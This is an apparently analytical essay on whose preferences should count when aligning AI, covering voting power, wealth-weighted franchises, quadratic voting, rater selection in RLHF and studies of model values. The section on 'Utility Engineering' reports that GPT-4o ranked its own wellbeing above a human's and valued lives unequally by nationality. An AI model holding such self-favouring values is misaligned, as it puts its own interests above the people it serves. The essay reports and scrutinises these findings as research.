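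A reader on Arbital doubts that giving everyone alive equal weight is the obvious choice. A rich person might propose weights based on current influence, and a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived. These are real alternatives, but people would argue about how to measure influence, and the dead can't be consulted. Counting living people is comparatively easy. Yudkowsky includes young children and isolated tribes, arguing that it would be wrong to ignore people just because they are powerless.

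Equal votes could become harder to defend if AI systems ever gained standing. Baum points out that AIs can be copied in large numbers and could outvote humanity. Giving each copy a vote would give control to whoever could make the most copies, but making the copies share one vote might be unfair if each had its own interests.

### Why weight is not the same as power

Suppose three voters have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs more than half of the total to pass. Any two of them can pass it, but none can pass it alone, so the voter with 2 votes has exactly as much power as the others. If one voter has 51 of the 100 votes, that voter decides everything and the other 49 votes have no effect.

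Das and Rezek (2018), in *Voting Power*, describe a classic example by the lawyer John Banzhaf. Five representatives have weights in proportion to their populations:

| Representative | Population | Votes | Relative power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40,000 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 20,000 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

Winning takes 5 of the 9 votes. A can win with any one ally, and the other four can win without A only if they all unite. B has twice as many votes as C but no more power, because whenever B is needed to win, C is just as useful.

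The *Banzhaf measure* is the share of all possible voting patterns in which a voter could change the result by switching sides. Here it is 14 out of 16 for A and 2 out of 16 for each of the others. The *Shapley–Shubik index* is the probability that a voter's votes secure the majority when voters join a proposal's supporters in a random order. It is 60% for A and 10% for each of the others, so A is six times as powerful as each of them by this index, compared with seven times by the Banzhaf measure.

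Das and Rezek mainly criticize such measures for assuming particular probabilities for how people vote. In the 49–49–2 example, the small voter decides every issue if the two large voters always disagree, and none if they always agree.

Power indices matter less when votes are weighted by stakes. Suppose the three voters' stakes really are 49, 49 and 2. When the two large stakes conflict, they cancel out, and total utility depends on what the third person wants, so that person's small vote should decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that stakes should determine weights rather than index scores. They add that weight and power are usually close in large electorates.

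A group's share of the votes can still differ greatly from its power over the outcome if its members vote as a bloc. Mill's limit, that an educated class must not be able to outvote everyone else, would allow that class to hold 49% of the votes. If its members always voted together and the other 51% were split equally among 51 independent people, those people could outvote the class only by agreeing unanimously. A developer who gives experts extra votes should therefore check how often they vote alike.

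A similar problem arises if a developer asks a panel in each country to vote and then combines the panels' decisions. In a group of 100 people who vote at random, one person's chance of deciding the result is about 8%. In a group of 400 it is about 4%, so the larger group's delegate should have only twice the power if everyone is to have equal influence. This is the *square root rule*, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. Kurz and colleagues show that it works approximately when people's views vary independently. When opinion differs mainly between countries, weights proportional to population come closer to giving everyone equal influence. A developer would therefore need to know how opinion varies within and between countries before claiming that everyone had an equal say.

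## What happens when votes are weighted by wealth or rank?

Several governments and organisations have weighted votes by wealth, despite principled objections. Economists do something similar without a vote when they use *cost-benefit analysis*, which adds up what the winners from a policy would pay to get it and subtracts what the losers would pay to prevent it. What people would pay depends on how strongly they feel, but also on how much money they have.

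### Willingness to pay as a vote

Suppose each person's utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Giving up 1% of your wealth then costs you about 0.01 in utility, however rich you are. So for a small gain of some other kind, you would pay up to about

utility gain × wealth.

Suppose a chatbot developer is considering a change that would help one rich person and harm twenty poorer people, each by 0.01.

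| | Change in utility | Willingness to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person with $1,000,000 | +0.01 | $10,000 for the change |
| Twenty people with $20,000 each | −0.20 in total | $4,000 in total against it |

The change passes the cost-benefit test by $6,000 but lowers total utility by 0.19. In effect, the rich person has 50 votes, so more than 50 of the poorer people would have to object to block the change.

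Defenders of the test point out that the rich person could pay each of the others $300, which would leave everyone better off. This is a good argument when someone actually makes the payments, but the test requires only that they be possible. Another defence is that governments can deal with inequality through taxes and judge each project by its total benefit in money, but a chatbot developer has no tax system.

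*Distributional weights* correct for wealth by counting a rich person's dollars for less. A common formula multiplies each person's dollars by

(reference wealth / person's wealth)^η,

where η measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone as they get richer. Logarithmic utility corresponds to η = 1. If the reference wealth is $20,000, each of the rich person's dollars counts for two cents. The $10,000 shrinks to $200, and the change fails by $3,800.

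Some climate models use weights that do the opposite. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that an ideal competitive market maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with more weight on people to whom an extra dollar is worth less. With logarithmic utility, these *Negishi weights* are proportional to how much each person can spend. If we measure that by wealth in the chatbot example, the rich person's utility counts 50 times as much as anyone else's. The weighted total is 50 × 0.01 − 20 × 0.01 = +0.3, so the change passes again.

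Modellers had a practical reason for this choice. If a climate model counts everyone's utility equally and allows money to move between regions, its optimal solution includes enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones. Governments weren't going to make those transfers, and the modellers wanted to study emissions separately. As a result, a given loss of wellbeing counts for less in a poor region than in a rich one, which critics consider indefensible when poor regions suffer much of the damage.

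Harsanyi's theorem allows both sets of weights, so a developer's promise to maximise "total welfare" is incomplete unless it specifies how much each person counts.

### Quadratic voting

People can also exaggerate when they are only asked what they would pay. In *quadratic voting*, which Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyse in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, people buy votes for or against a proposal at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100.

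Suppose someone would gain *v* dollars if their side won, and believes that each vote they buy raises the chance of winning by *p*. Buying *n* votes is worth *pvn* to them and costs *n*². Each further vote costs about 2*n*, so they stop buying when 2*n* = *pv*, which gives

*n* = *pv*/2.

Someone with twice as much at stake therefore buys twice as many votes. If everyone has the same *p*, each side's vote total is proportional to its total stake, so the side with more at stake wins. Stake-based weights give the same result, but they require someone to certify each person's stakes.

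Other prices don't work as well. If every vote cost the same, people whose preference fell below a certain strength would buy none, and everyone else would buy as many as they could afford. If the price were the cube of the number of votes, someone with four times as much at stake would buy only twice as many. Lalley and Weyl prove that only the square makes votes proportional to what people stand to gain, and that the outcome approaches the efficient one as the number of voters grows. This depends on people agreeing about *p*, which is a strong assumption when some issues look close to one voter and hopeless to another. According to *Quadratic Voting*, a wiki article on Progress.org, Goodman and Porter showed that the method produces the best policy only under restrictive conditions.

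"Efficient" here is also measured in money. The rich keep their advantage even though each additional vote costs more. The millionaire in the chatbot example would pay up to $10,000 and each of the others up to $200, so the millionaire buys 50 votes for every one of theirs and wins by 50 to 20. The millionaire's bill is 2,500 times as large as each of theirs, but the millionaire still thinks it worth paying. Quadratic voting with real money draws more honest answers from people than the cost-benefit test does, but it has the same bias toward the rich.

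The remedy is to replace money with "voice credits", as Lalley and Weyl describe in *Quadratic Voting* (2018). If everyone gets the same number of credits to buy votes with, wealth no longer matters, but people need several issues to spend them on. With only one issue, people have no other use for their credits, so everyone casts the same number of votes and the result is ordinary majority rule.

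Suppose each person has 100 credits to spend on a developer's questions about how a chatbot should behave.

| What the person cares about | Votes cast | Credits spent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assisted dying only | 10 | 100 |
| Assisted dying and bluntness, in the ratio 4 to 3 | 8 and 6 | 64 + 36 |
| Four questions equally | 5 on each | 25 × 4 |

These votes show what matters most to each person, but they can't show whether one person has more at stake overall than another. Goodin and Tanasoca's proposal to give everyone the same total voting power has the same limitation.

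A voting system with equal credits also needs protection against vote trading. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) points out that people who secretly buy or trade votes can avoid spending more credits on each extra vote. A person who spends 100 credits alone gets 10 votes on an issue, but 100 people who each spend one credit on that person's behalf add 100 votes. Fake accounts would have the same effect. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites earlier work by Weyl that found quadratic voting somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud, but the 2024 paper also describes new ways to collude.

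### Sweden's tax-weighted votes

The most detailed evidence on wealth-weighted voting comes from rural Sweden, where from 1863 to 1909 local taxpayers had votes in proportion to their taxable income, with no upper limit. Companies could vote too. Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors (2021), in *The causal effect of political power on the provision of public education*, report that the average taxpayer had about 50 votes, while one industrial firm had 87,974 in 1900. In 1871, a single taxpayer held a majority in 54 of the roughly 2,400 local governments. A typical local government had 1,540 inhabitants, of whom 156 could vote, and often fewer than ten people came to a meeting.

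The old parliament of nobles, clergy, burghers and landowning farmers adopted this rule unanimously. Companies were so few and small at the time that nobody foresaw its effect. As industry grew, so did industrialists' share of the votes. People with non-farm incomes held a majority of the votes in 206 of 2,336 local governments in 1872, and in 781 of 2,354 by 1909.

Landowners relied on cheap labour, which railways and factories could draw away, while industrialists needed railways to move their goods. *Extended right to vote kick-started the economic development in Sweden* (Tyrefors Hinnerich, 2017) reports that a 10-percentage-point rise in industrialists' vote share made a local railway 15 to 17 percentage points more likely. *One coin*, a doctoral thesis on the reform, estimates that access to a railway raised a place's real non-farm income by about 130% over 30 years.

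Cause and effect are hard to separate, because railways also raised industrialists' profits and so gave them more votes. But the finding fits records of landowning farmers opposing railways at town meetings, and it seems plausible that the voting rule sped up industrialisation.

People with few or no votes gained in some ways and lost in others. Where industrialists took power, farm workers had higher real wages, shorter hours and fewer coercive contracts, according to Tyrefors Hinnerich. But spending on poor relief fell, and death rates were higher in places that industrialised early.

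The evidence on schools is contradictory. Lindgren and colleagues studied 2,193 local governments between 1881 and 1909. Because votes were weighted by income, richer places might have spent more on schools whoever was in charge. To rule this out, they checked whether the relationship between non-farm voters' share of the vote and school spending changed once those voters gained a majority. Below 50%, a larger non-farm share made no difference to spending, but above 50% spending rose with it. They conclude that spending was 90–120% higher where non-farm voters held all the votes than where landowners had a majority.

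That figure looks too high. The variable for non-farm votes above the halfway mark can rise only from 0 to 0.5 in their equations, but they interpret its coefficient as though it rose to 1. Using half the coefficient gives an increase of about 40–50%, which is still large.

Andersson and Berger (2016), in *Elites and the Expansion of Education in 19th-century Sweden*, studied 1,150 municipalities in the early 1870s and found that those where at least one voter held 10% or more of the votes spent 43% more per taxpayer on primary schools than the others. The gap narrowed but remained after they accounted for income and land values. Spending was also lower where more people could vote. A later version, *Elites and the expansion of education in nineteenth‐century Sweden* (2019), covers more than 2,000 local governments and finds that landed elites spent more than capitalist ones. However, Tyrefors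 Hinnerich, in a 2017 account of research with Lindgren and Pettersson-Lidbom, said that school spending fell where industrialists gained power, because railway loans strained local budgets.

Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Andersson and Berger compared different places at one time, while Lindgren and colleagues followed the same places for decades. Following places over time usually isolates a cause better, but I would not put much weight on either answer, because the same three researchers have reported effects with opposite signs.

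In Sweden, weighted voting also gave landowners a reason to protect their advantage by blocking industry, because they knew that industrial growth would give their rivals more votes. Tyrefors Hinnerich, Lindgren and Pettersson-Lidbom (2017), in *Political Power, Resistance to Technological Change and Economic Development*, found that exploitative institutions persisted in places landowners had controlled, even after universal suffrage arrived in 1919. Landowners also resisted safeguards such as the 1862 law's guarantee of votes for tenants, which was meant to make it harder for large landowners to hold a majority. Uppenberg and Olsson, in *Under the Landlord's Thumb*, studied tenants' contracts, legal appeals and the minutes of municipal boards, and found that landlords did not trust deference alone to keep them in power.

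### Prussia's three classes

Prussia weighted votes by tax, using three broad classes. Officials ranked the male taxpayers in each municipality from the highest payer down and divided them into classes, each paying a third of the tax. Each class chose the same number of delegates, who then elected the members of parliament. Becker and Hornung (2020), in *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-class Franchise*, report that a first-class voter had on average about 17.5 times the voting weight of a third-class voter.

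The cut-offs could be very arbitrary. In one ward in Pomerania in 1861, two men made up the first class, two more the second, and the remaining 160 voters the third. The poorer of the two second-class voters paid 189 thalers in tax, less than twice the 102 thalers paid by the richest man in the third class, but he had 80 times as much influence because he shared his class's vote with one other man rather than 159.

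Historians have generally assumed that this system favoured conservative landowners. Becker and Hornung tested the assumption with all 329 recorded votes in the lower house between 1867 and 1903. They estimated each member's position on a scale from who voted with whom, then compared members from constituencies where voting weight was more concentrated with members from those where it was less concentrated.

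Members from the more unequal constituencies were more liberal, even after Becker and Hornung accounted for religion, literacy, industry and the distribution of land. The effect was moderate. Moving from a constituency near the bottom of the range of vote inequality to one near the top shifted a member about 20% of the way towards the liberal end. The effect was stronger where there were many large firms, which suggests that factory owners used their votes to get the policies they wanted.

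"Liberal" here meant supporting low taxes, free markets and, in the votes Becker and Hornung examined most closely, free primary schooling and a new canal, but not sharing power with workers. The Social Democrats won no seats in the Prussian parliament until 1908, though they had held seats since 1871 in the national parliament, where men had equal votes. All the constituencies in the study used the three-class system, so the results don't show how members would have voted under equal suffrage. When parliament considered abolishing the system in 1912, members from areas where a few people owned most of the land tended to vote to keep it.

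On religious questions, such as the power of the Catholic Church, the concentration of votes made no difference once Becker and Hornung accounted for the share of Protestants. Religious disagreement cut across the classes, so giving the rich more votes didn't favour either side.

### Belgium's extra votes for property and education

Belgium came closer to Mill's proposal. After a general strike in 1893, it gave every man aged 25 or over one vote. Older heads of households who paid a small tax on their homes got another, as did owners of modest property or savings. Men who had a higher education diploma or had held certain public positions got two extra votes. Nobody could have more than three votes.

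The cap kept any individual from dominating, as the largest taxpayers did in Sweden, but the men with extra votes could still outvote everyone else, which Mill had said must never happen. At the first election, in 1894, about 850,000 of the 1.37 million voters had a single vote. They made up 62% of the voters but had 40% of the votes.

The reform was still a big step towards equality, since only about 137,000 men could vote before it. The socialists immediately won 28 seats, while their counterparts in Prussia had none. But many workers objected to their votes counting for less and held general strikes for equal votes in 1902 and 1913. Belgium adopted one vote per man in 1919, and the Catholic Party lost the majority it had held since 1884. The First World War and a lower voting age could also explain some of that loss.

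### Votes for contributors

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights votes to keep its largest funders involved. As Petróczy (2026) explains in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, each of the 191 member countries gets the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 units of its *quota*, measured in the IMF's own unit of account. The quota roughly reflects the size of a country's economy and determines how much the country pays in and how much it can borrow.

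Weighting votes by financial contribution makes sense for the International Monetary Fund, because countries would be reluctant to put large sums into a fund that borrowers could control. Most decisions need 50% of the votes, but some important ones need 85%. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block these alone, including any change to the quotas that largely determine each country's votes. Partly for this reason, voting shares have been slow to reflect the growth of countries such as China and India.

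Petróczy reviews several studies that find American power exceeds even the country's share of the votes. One of them considers restoring basic votes to their original importance in 1946, which would help poorer countries but leave the United States with outsized power. Another proposal is a double majority, which would require the support of most countries as well as most of the weighted votes. This seems a sensible compromise, since large contributors could still block decisions they found unacceptable but couldn't impose decisions on most of the members.

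Many blockchain organisations take the idea further by letting people vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own, on matters such as how to spend shared funds or change the software. Supporters argue that large holders should have more say because they lose most if the organisation fails. Token voting also stops people from gaining votes by opening more accounts. Anyone can open any number of anonymous accounts, so this would be possible with one vote per account or with quadratic voting.

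Voting power has often become very concentrated. In 2022, the analysis company Chainalysis reported that in ten large organisations of this kind, less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Token holders may also have no lasting stake in the organisation. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency and used it to acquire a two-thirds majority in a project called Beanstalk. The attacker then voted to transfer the project's funds, which cost Beanstalk about $180 million, and repaid the loan in the same transaction.

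### Would wealth-weighted votes suit an AI system?

Most of these systems don't take account of how strongly people feel, although one argument for them is that they do. The Swedish firm with 87,974 votes had them on every question, whether or not it cared about the answer. Only quadratic voting requires people to give something up for a particular outcome, and it works without money.

A better argument for weighted votes is that they persuade the powerful to take part. The IMF might not exist in its present form with equal votes, and the countries and companies that own most of the computing power could likewise refuse to join an international agreement on AI. But giving the powerful more votes can cause others to withdraw their support, as Belgium's strikes suggest. A double majority, or a veto over a short list of matters, would give large contributors some security while losing less of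 that support.

Weighting votes by wealth sometimes had encouraging results in Sweden and Prussia, where it moved power towards people who wanted railways and open markets. But those results depended on what was profitable at the time, and industrialists shared only some of the workers' interests. Similarly, the largest buyers of AI systems might want accurate and reliable answers, which would help everyone. Some might also want tools that monitor their employees closely, and the employees would have few votes to oppose them.

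None of these studies directly compares wealth-weighted votes with equal votes in otherwise similar places, and they mostly concern economic policy. The Prussian result on religion suggests that weighting by wealth might not change a vote on assisted dying much, if rich and poor people are split in similar ways. Weighting would matter more for questions such as whether a chatbot should help tenants challenge their landlords. A developer could check the effect beforehand by counting the same ballots with and without the weights.

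Self-reinforcing advantage is a more serious worry for AI than it was for Swedish railways. If people with more money get more say over how AI systems behave, and those systems then help them make more money, their share of the votes will grow without anyone deciding that it should. The Swedish parliament couldn't foresee this over 40 years, and AI could change the distribution of wealth much faster. Any scheme that used such weights would need a cap and an expiry date, and ideally a rule that the weights can be renewed only by a vote in which everyone counts equally.

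Giving each participant equal voice credits looks like the most useful idea for a developer to borrow when consulting the public. People who care a lot about one question could gain more influence over it by giving up influence over other questions, and the rich would have no advantage. The developer would have to verify that each participant is a real person with only one account, and ask enough questions to give participants a meaningful choice about where to spend their credits.

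## Whose preferences count in today's AI systems?

Today's AI systems give some people more influence than others, mostly without anyone having decided how much each person should count. One cause is the choice of raters. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a small, unfiltered model's answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

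People who rated the same answer gave different scores about 85% of the time, and some of the differences were between groups. The researchers then trained seven models on one group's ratings at a time, using the same number of ratings from each group they compared.

| Groups | Difference in ratings | Difference between the trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women and men | Men saw 18% less toxicity | Women's ratings made answers 3.5 points less toxic |
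| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives saw 27% more emotional awareness | Liberals' ratings raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points more |
| White and Black raters | Black raters saw 44% more emotional awareness | White raters' ratings raised it by 4.6 points more |

The differences between models are in percentage points. The differences in ratings come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than distances on the five-point scale.

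In each case, the harsher group's ratings changed the model more, perhaps because harsh ratings leave more for training to correct. But GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results. Although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, its scores may reflect some groups' ideas of emotional awareness more than others'. Black raters, for example, might not find the model trained on White raters' scores more emotionally aware.

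Raters also disagreed a lot within each group. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hiring equal numbers of men and women, or of liberals and conservatives, would therefore not guarantee a full range of views.

The method of combining ratings had larger effects. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points and training on averages by 23, but training on the majority's rating reduced it by only 16. The majority method probably did worse because it ignores a lone rater who finds an answer offensive. A lack of training data is an unlikely explanation, since averaging also leaves only one score per answer. People who worry more about overcautious chatbots than toxic ones might still prefer the majority method.

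### Who writes the rules and who rates the answers?

Developers influence the ratings before anyone rates an answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants, and it counted against an applicant to agree with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

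This screening makes sense if the raters' job is to apply the researchers' standards, but it would be misleading to say that the resulting model reflects what people in general prefer.

Quality control can also change whose views count. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing careless answers is reasonable, but the inconsistent ratings leaned in one direction, so a developer who removes them should check which views disappear.

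Pay affects who takes part in studies. According to *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states but can be significant money elsewhere. Consulting a product's users instead introduces a different bias. Dai describes polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

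### Voting early and often

In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay obscenities. Each message to Tay was in effect a vote, and people could vote as often as they liked. Those who wanted to corrupt it had a reason to send many messages, while those who were content with it had little reason to send any.

The same problem can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose 100 people give feedback on a chatbot. Five enthusiasts rate 100 answers each, and the other 95 people rate two each. The enthusiasts supply 500 of the 690 ratings, or 72%, so a reward model fitted to all the ratings would mostly learn what they like.

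A developer could give each person the same total weight by dividing the weight of each rating by the number of ratings that person gave. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, discusses this method for an imaginary AI assistant that learns from academics' reviews of papers. Senior researchers and native English speakers tend to write more reviews, so weighting by volume favours them. A junior researcher might write only a short review because they work 60 hours a week, even if they have more to say. Equal weights correct for differences in volume but make the results noisier, because the results then depend more on people who gave little data.

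The slides also describe the risk of a feedback loop, in which people the assistant serves badly use it less and so provide even less data. In their illustration, a 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. But the gap grows only if quality rises more than proportionally with the amount of data. If each extra rating helps less than the one before, as often happens in machine learning, the gap in this model shrinks instead. A developer would have to measure each group's results over time to find out whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

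### Does the market weight people by wealth?

People can also influence AI by paying for it. Companies build what customers will buy, and customers usually want an assistant that works for them rather than for humanity as a whole. An AI that does what people want may therefore mostly serve their consumption, and people with more money can buy more of its work. This gives the preferences of the rich more weight even if no one decides that it should, much as purchasing power does in cost-benefit analysis.

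This would also give little weight to moral ideals that people hold but rarely pay for. In 2019, gifts and charity made up only about 3% of a typical American household's spending. Many people dislike animal suffering but still buy meat, and animals have no money to outbid them.

One reply is that moral views already influence markets. Many companies promised to switch to cage-free eggs after campaigners pressured them, although few shoppers were buying such eggs. Laws also limit what customers can buy, and employees of AI companies can build in their own values at some cost in profit. These forces limit the influence of purchasing power, but campaigners and employees are not representative of the public either.

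Another reply is that people's selfish wants may be easy to satisfy once everyone is much richer, leaving more money for moral causes. That could happen, but people today are far richer than their ancestors, and it isn't obvious that they give away a larger share of their income. The gap between what people buy and what they believe may also be smaller than it looks. For example, most people who buy meat probably think eating it is acceptable.

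The purchasing-power argument seems strongest as a prediction about which products companies build and whose tasks they work hardest to automate. It is less useful for predicting how a chatbot answers a moral question, since a company can give the same answer to everyone, including people who pay nothing.

### Whose views do models reflect?

Early research compared models' answers with opinion surveys. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, cite work by Santurkar and colleagues in which older OpenAI models that usually gave liberal answers gave notably conservative ones about religion. Later datasets such as PRISM (2024) collected people's feedback on the models themselves. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 21 models and 15,000 people in five countries, in which Zhang and colleagues found that the models' preferences varied much less than the people's.

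Models and people also differ in how they complete everyday tasks. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared six models with 100 crowdworkers on 30 tasks chosen because they were likely to reveal values. All six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers on 21 of the tasks. The models also differed from one another on 27 tasks, so a user's choice of product can matter. Because 100 crowdworkers are a small sample of humanity, the study doesn't show whose values the models share.

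The results also depend on what a model is doing when researchers test it. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which had "cooler people". The models chose with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. On subjective questions, the gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and "Global South" countries moved by 1.9 places on average. All five models leaned more towards the Global South in the video script and more towards the Global North without any context.

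Trhlik and colleagues found that models from France (Mistral), China (Alibaba's Qwen family) and the United States (Anthropic) leaned towards the Global South on subjective questions, whereas an earlier study had concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North. A single test without context could therefore mislead people about whom a model favours.

### How do models trade off people's lives?

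Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how much models value different people's lives. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a coffee mug or physicists discovering a new particle. They showed 23 models two at a time and asked which implied state of the world the model preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen to fit

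P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. This resembles the Bradley-Terry model, except that some outcomes can have more variable utilities than others. Larger models were more consistent. Fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle in the largest ones.

To compare lives, the researchers fitted the utility of saving *N* people from a given country with the formula *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for countries X and Y, the model is indifferent between saving *N*<sub>X</sub> people from X and *N*<sub>Y</sub> from Y when

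*N*<sub>X</sub> / *N*<sub>Y</sub> = exp((*b*<sub>Y</sub> − *b*<sub>X</sub>) / *a*).

On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Of the 11 nationalities, it ranked Nigerian lives highest and American lives lowest. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The exponential makes these exchange rates very sensitive. If *a* is 0.2, a difference of only 0.46 in utility produces a tenfold exchange rate. If a model's choices depend little on how many people are saved, *a* will be small, so a modest preference between countries can appear as an enormous exchange rate. One exchange rate in the original chart of individuals' wellbeing was 6.4 × 10²¹, which probably reflects the formula more than any real trade-off.

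Khan and colleagues tested whether the answers depended on forcing the model to choose. When they gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. Without that option, it favoured some countries over others. The forced choices might therefore reflect how GPT-4o breaks ties. But Khan and colleagues didn't recalculate the exchange rates, and breaking ties wouldn't explain why a model chose one life over several.

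Another problem is that the question asks about states of the world, so a model may consider what an event implies as well as who benefits. News that doctors saved an American from malaria, for example, might suggest an outbreak in a country where the disease is rare. Mazeika has also said that exchange rates come much closer to one when models reason before they answer.

Later tests found the utilities less stable than the original results suggested. Trhlik and colleagues measured utilities for 50 outcomes in five contexts. The categories stayed in broadly the same order, but changing the context shifted the exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47.

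Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, improved outcomes in seven steps and had models choose between each step and the same alternative. A consistent model should never choose an outcome less often after it improves. GPT-5.4 passed in 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54% and 74%. The test is strict because one small dip counts as failure, and seven different values in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries. So the models do have some consistent priorities, but they don't trade off human lives at fixed exchange rates. A developer who plans to use a model to allocate medical care should test it on that task.

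In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They drew the citizens' profiles from American census data and simulated each one's preferences. Training a model on the results reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios.

People simulated by a model cannot correct it when it misrepresents them. Khan and colleagues asked models to answer surveys as people from 15 countries would. Even with optimised prompts, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was on average 1.9 times the gap between different countries' answers.

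### Who has no vote at all?

People in countries that researchers don't sample have no direct say. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and Germany are a narrow base, and even the 19 countries in CoVal leave out most of the world. Incomplete data also makes the problem harder to detect. For example, Khan and colleagues could use only the 65 countries with complete survey results in one of their tests.

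Children are easier to consult, but developers usually recruit adults. Baum suggests that leaving children out may do limited harm if their parents have a say, because parents care about their children's success. But young people can hold different views. For example, they are more accepting of gay and transgender people, which matters for a chatbot that discusses relationships.

Future generations need someone to speak for them. If that person cast one vote for each person who might live over the next billion years, the people alive today would have almost no influence. Giving future generations a fixed share of the votes would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the share. Baum adds that the choice of whose preferences count could determine who exists. If only present humans have a say, an AI might prevent the creation of technologically enhanced "posthumans", who would probably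 have wanted to exist.

Animals can't answer questionnaires. Researchers can observe their behaviour or scan their brains, but they have to guess the animals' preferences from the results. Robots already manage livestock on some farms. Baum warns that if these robots learned their values only from farm managers, they could treat animals worse than human workers do, because some workers feel sympathy for the animals. Giving livestock standing might improve their treatment but reduce the food supply, and a robot might conclude that it should set them free.

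AI systems have no formal vote, but they already influence other AI systems. In constitution-style training, how one model interprets the written principles affects what the next model learns. AI judgments therefore carry weight, but this doesn't imply that AIs have interests of their own.

If AIs ever deserved standing, their ability to multiply would create a harder problem, because they could outvote humans. Baum compares excluding them merely because they would win to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the Black majority. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would avoid this by never building AIs that deserve standing. That seems safer than building them and then arguing about their votes, but it might mean giving up some of the most capable systems, and developers may not know which systems would deserve standing.

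### Why can't a vote settle who may vote?

Political theorists call the question of who belongs in a democratic electorate the *boundary problem*. Suppose a developer asks 100 adults whether 40 teenagers should have a say in how a tutoring chatbot behaves, and the adults vote no by 55 to 45. If the teenagers could also vote, 38 would vote yes and two no, and the proposal would pass by 83 to 57.

Suppose a developer holds a vote on whether teenagers should take part, and adults voting alone would exclude them, but adults and teenagers voting together would include them. To decide which vote is valid, the developer must already know whether teenagers are entitled to take part.

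The developer therefore has to choose the first electorate without a vote, using some other criterion. One option is to include everyone the decision affects, which favours including the teenagers because they will use the tutor. Another is to require a minimum level of competence, which might exclude younger children. People can challenge either criterion, and the developer can change the electorate later.

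A developer can record the votes of adults and teenagers separately and compare the results with and without the teenagers. If both groups want an AI tutor to explain its answers, the developer can adopt that policy without deciding who should get to vote.

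## Can people gain by voting dishonestly?

Even after a developer has decided whose votes to count, voters can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their views. Suppose 100 people use the Borda count to choose between three draft policies for a chatbot, and 55 rank them X, Y, Z while 45 rank them Y, X, Z. X wins if everyone votes honestly, but the 45 can make Y win by ranking the policies Y, Z, X instead.

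| Policy | Points if everyone is honest | Points if the 45 report Y, Z, X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 155 | 110 |
| Y | 145 | 145 |
| Z | 0 | 45 |

Each false ballot takes one point from X, so Y wins by 145 to 144 if only 11 of the 45 lie. If all 45 lie and the other side retaliates by ranking Y last, X wins again with 110 points, but Z, the policy everyone honestly ranks last, comes close with 100.

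### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voting rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a theorem about rules that accept any ranking of the options from each voter and always pick a single winner without using chance. When at least three options can win, such a rule is strategyproof only if it has a dictator, a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

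The theorem is closely related to Arrow's. Given a strategyproof rule, we can build a collective ranking by taking each pair of options, moving both to the top of every ballot, and checking which one wins. This ranking satisfies Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship, so by his theorem it must have a dictator, and so must the original rule.

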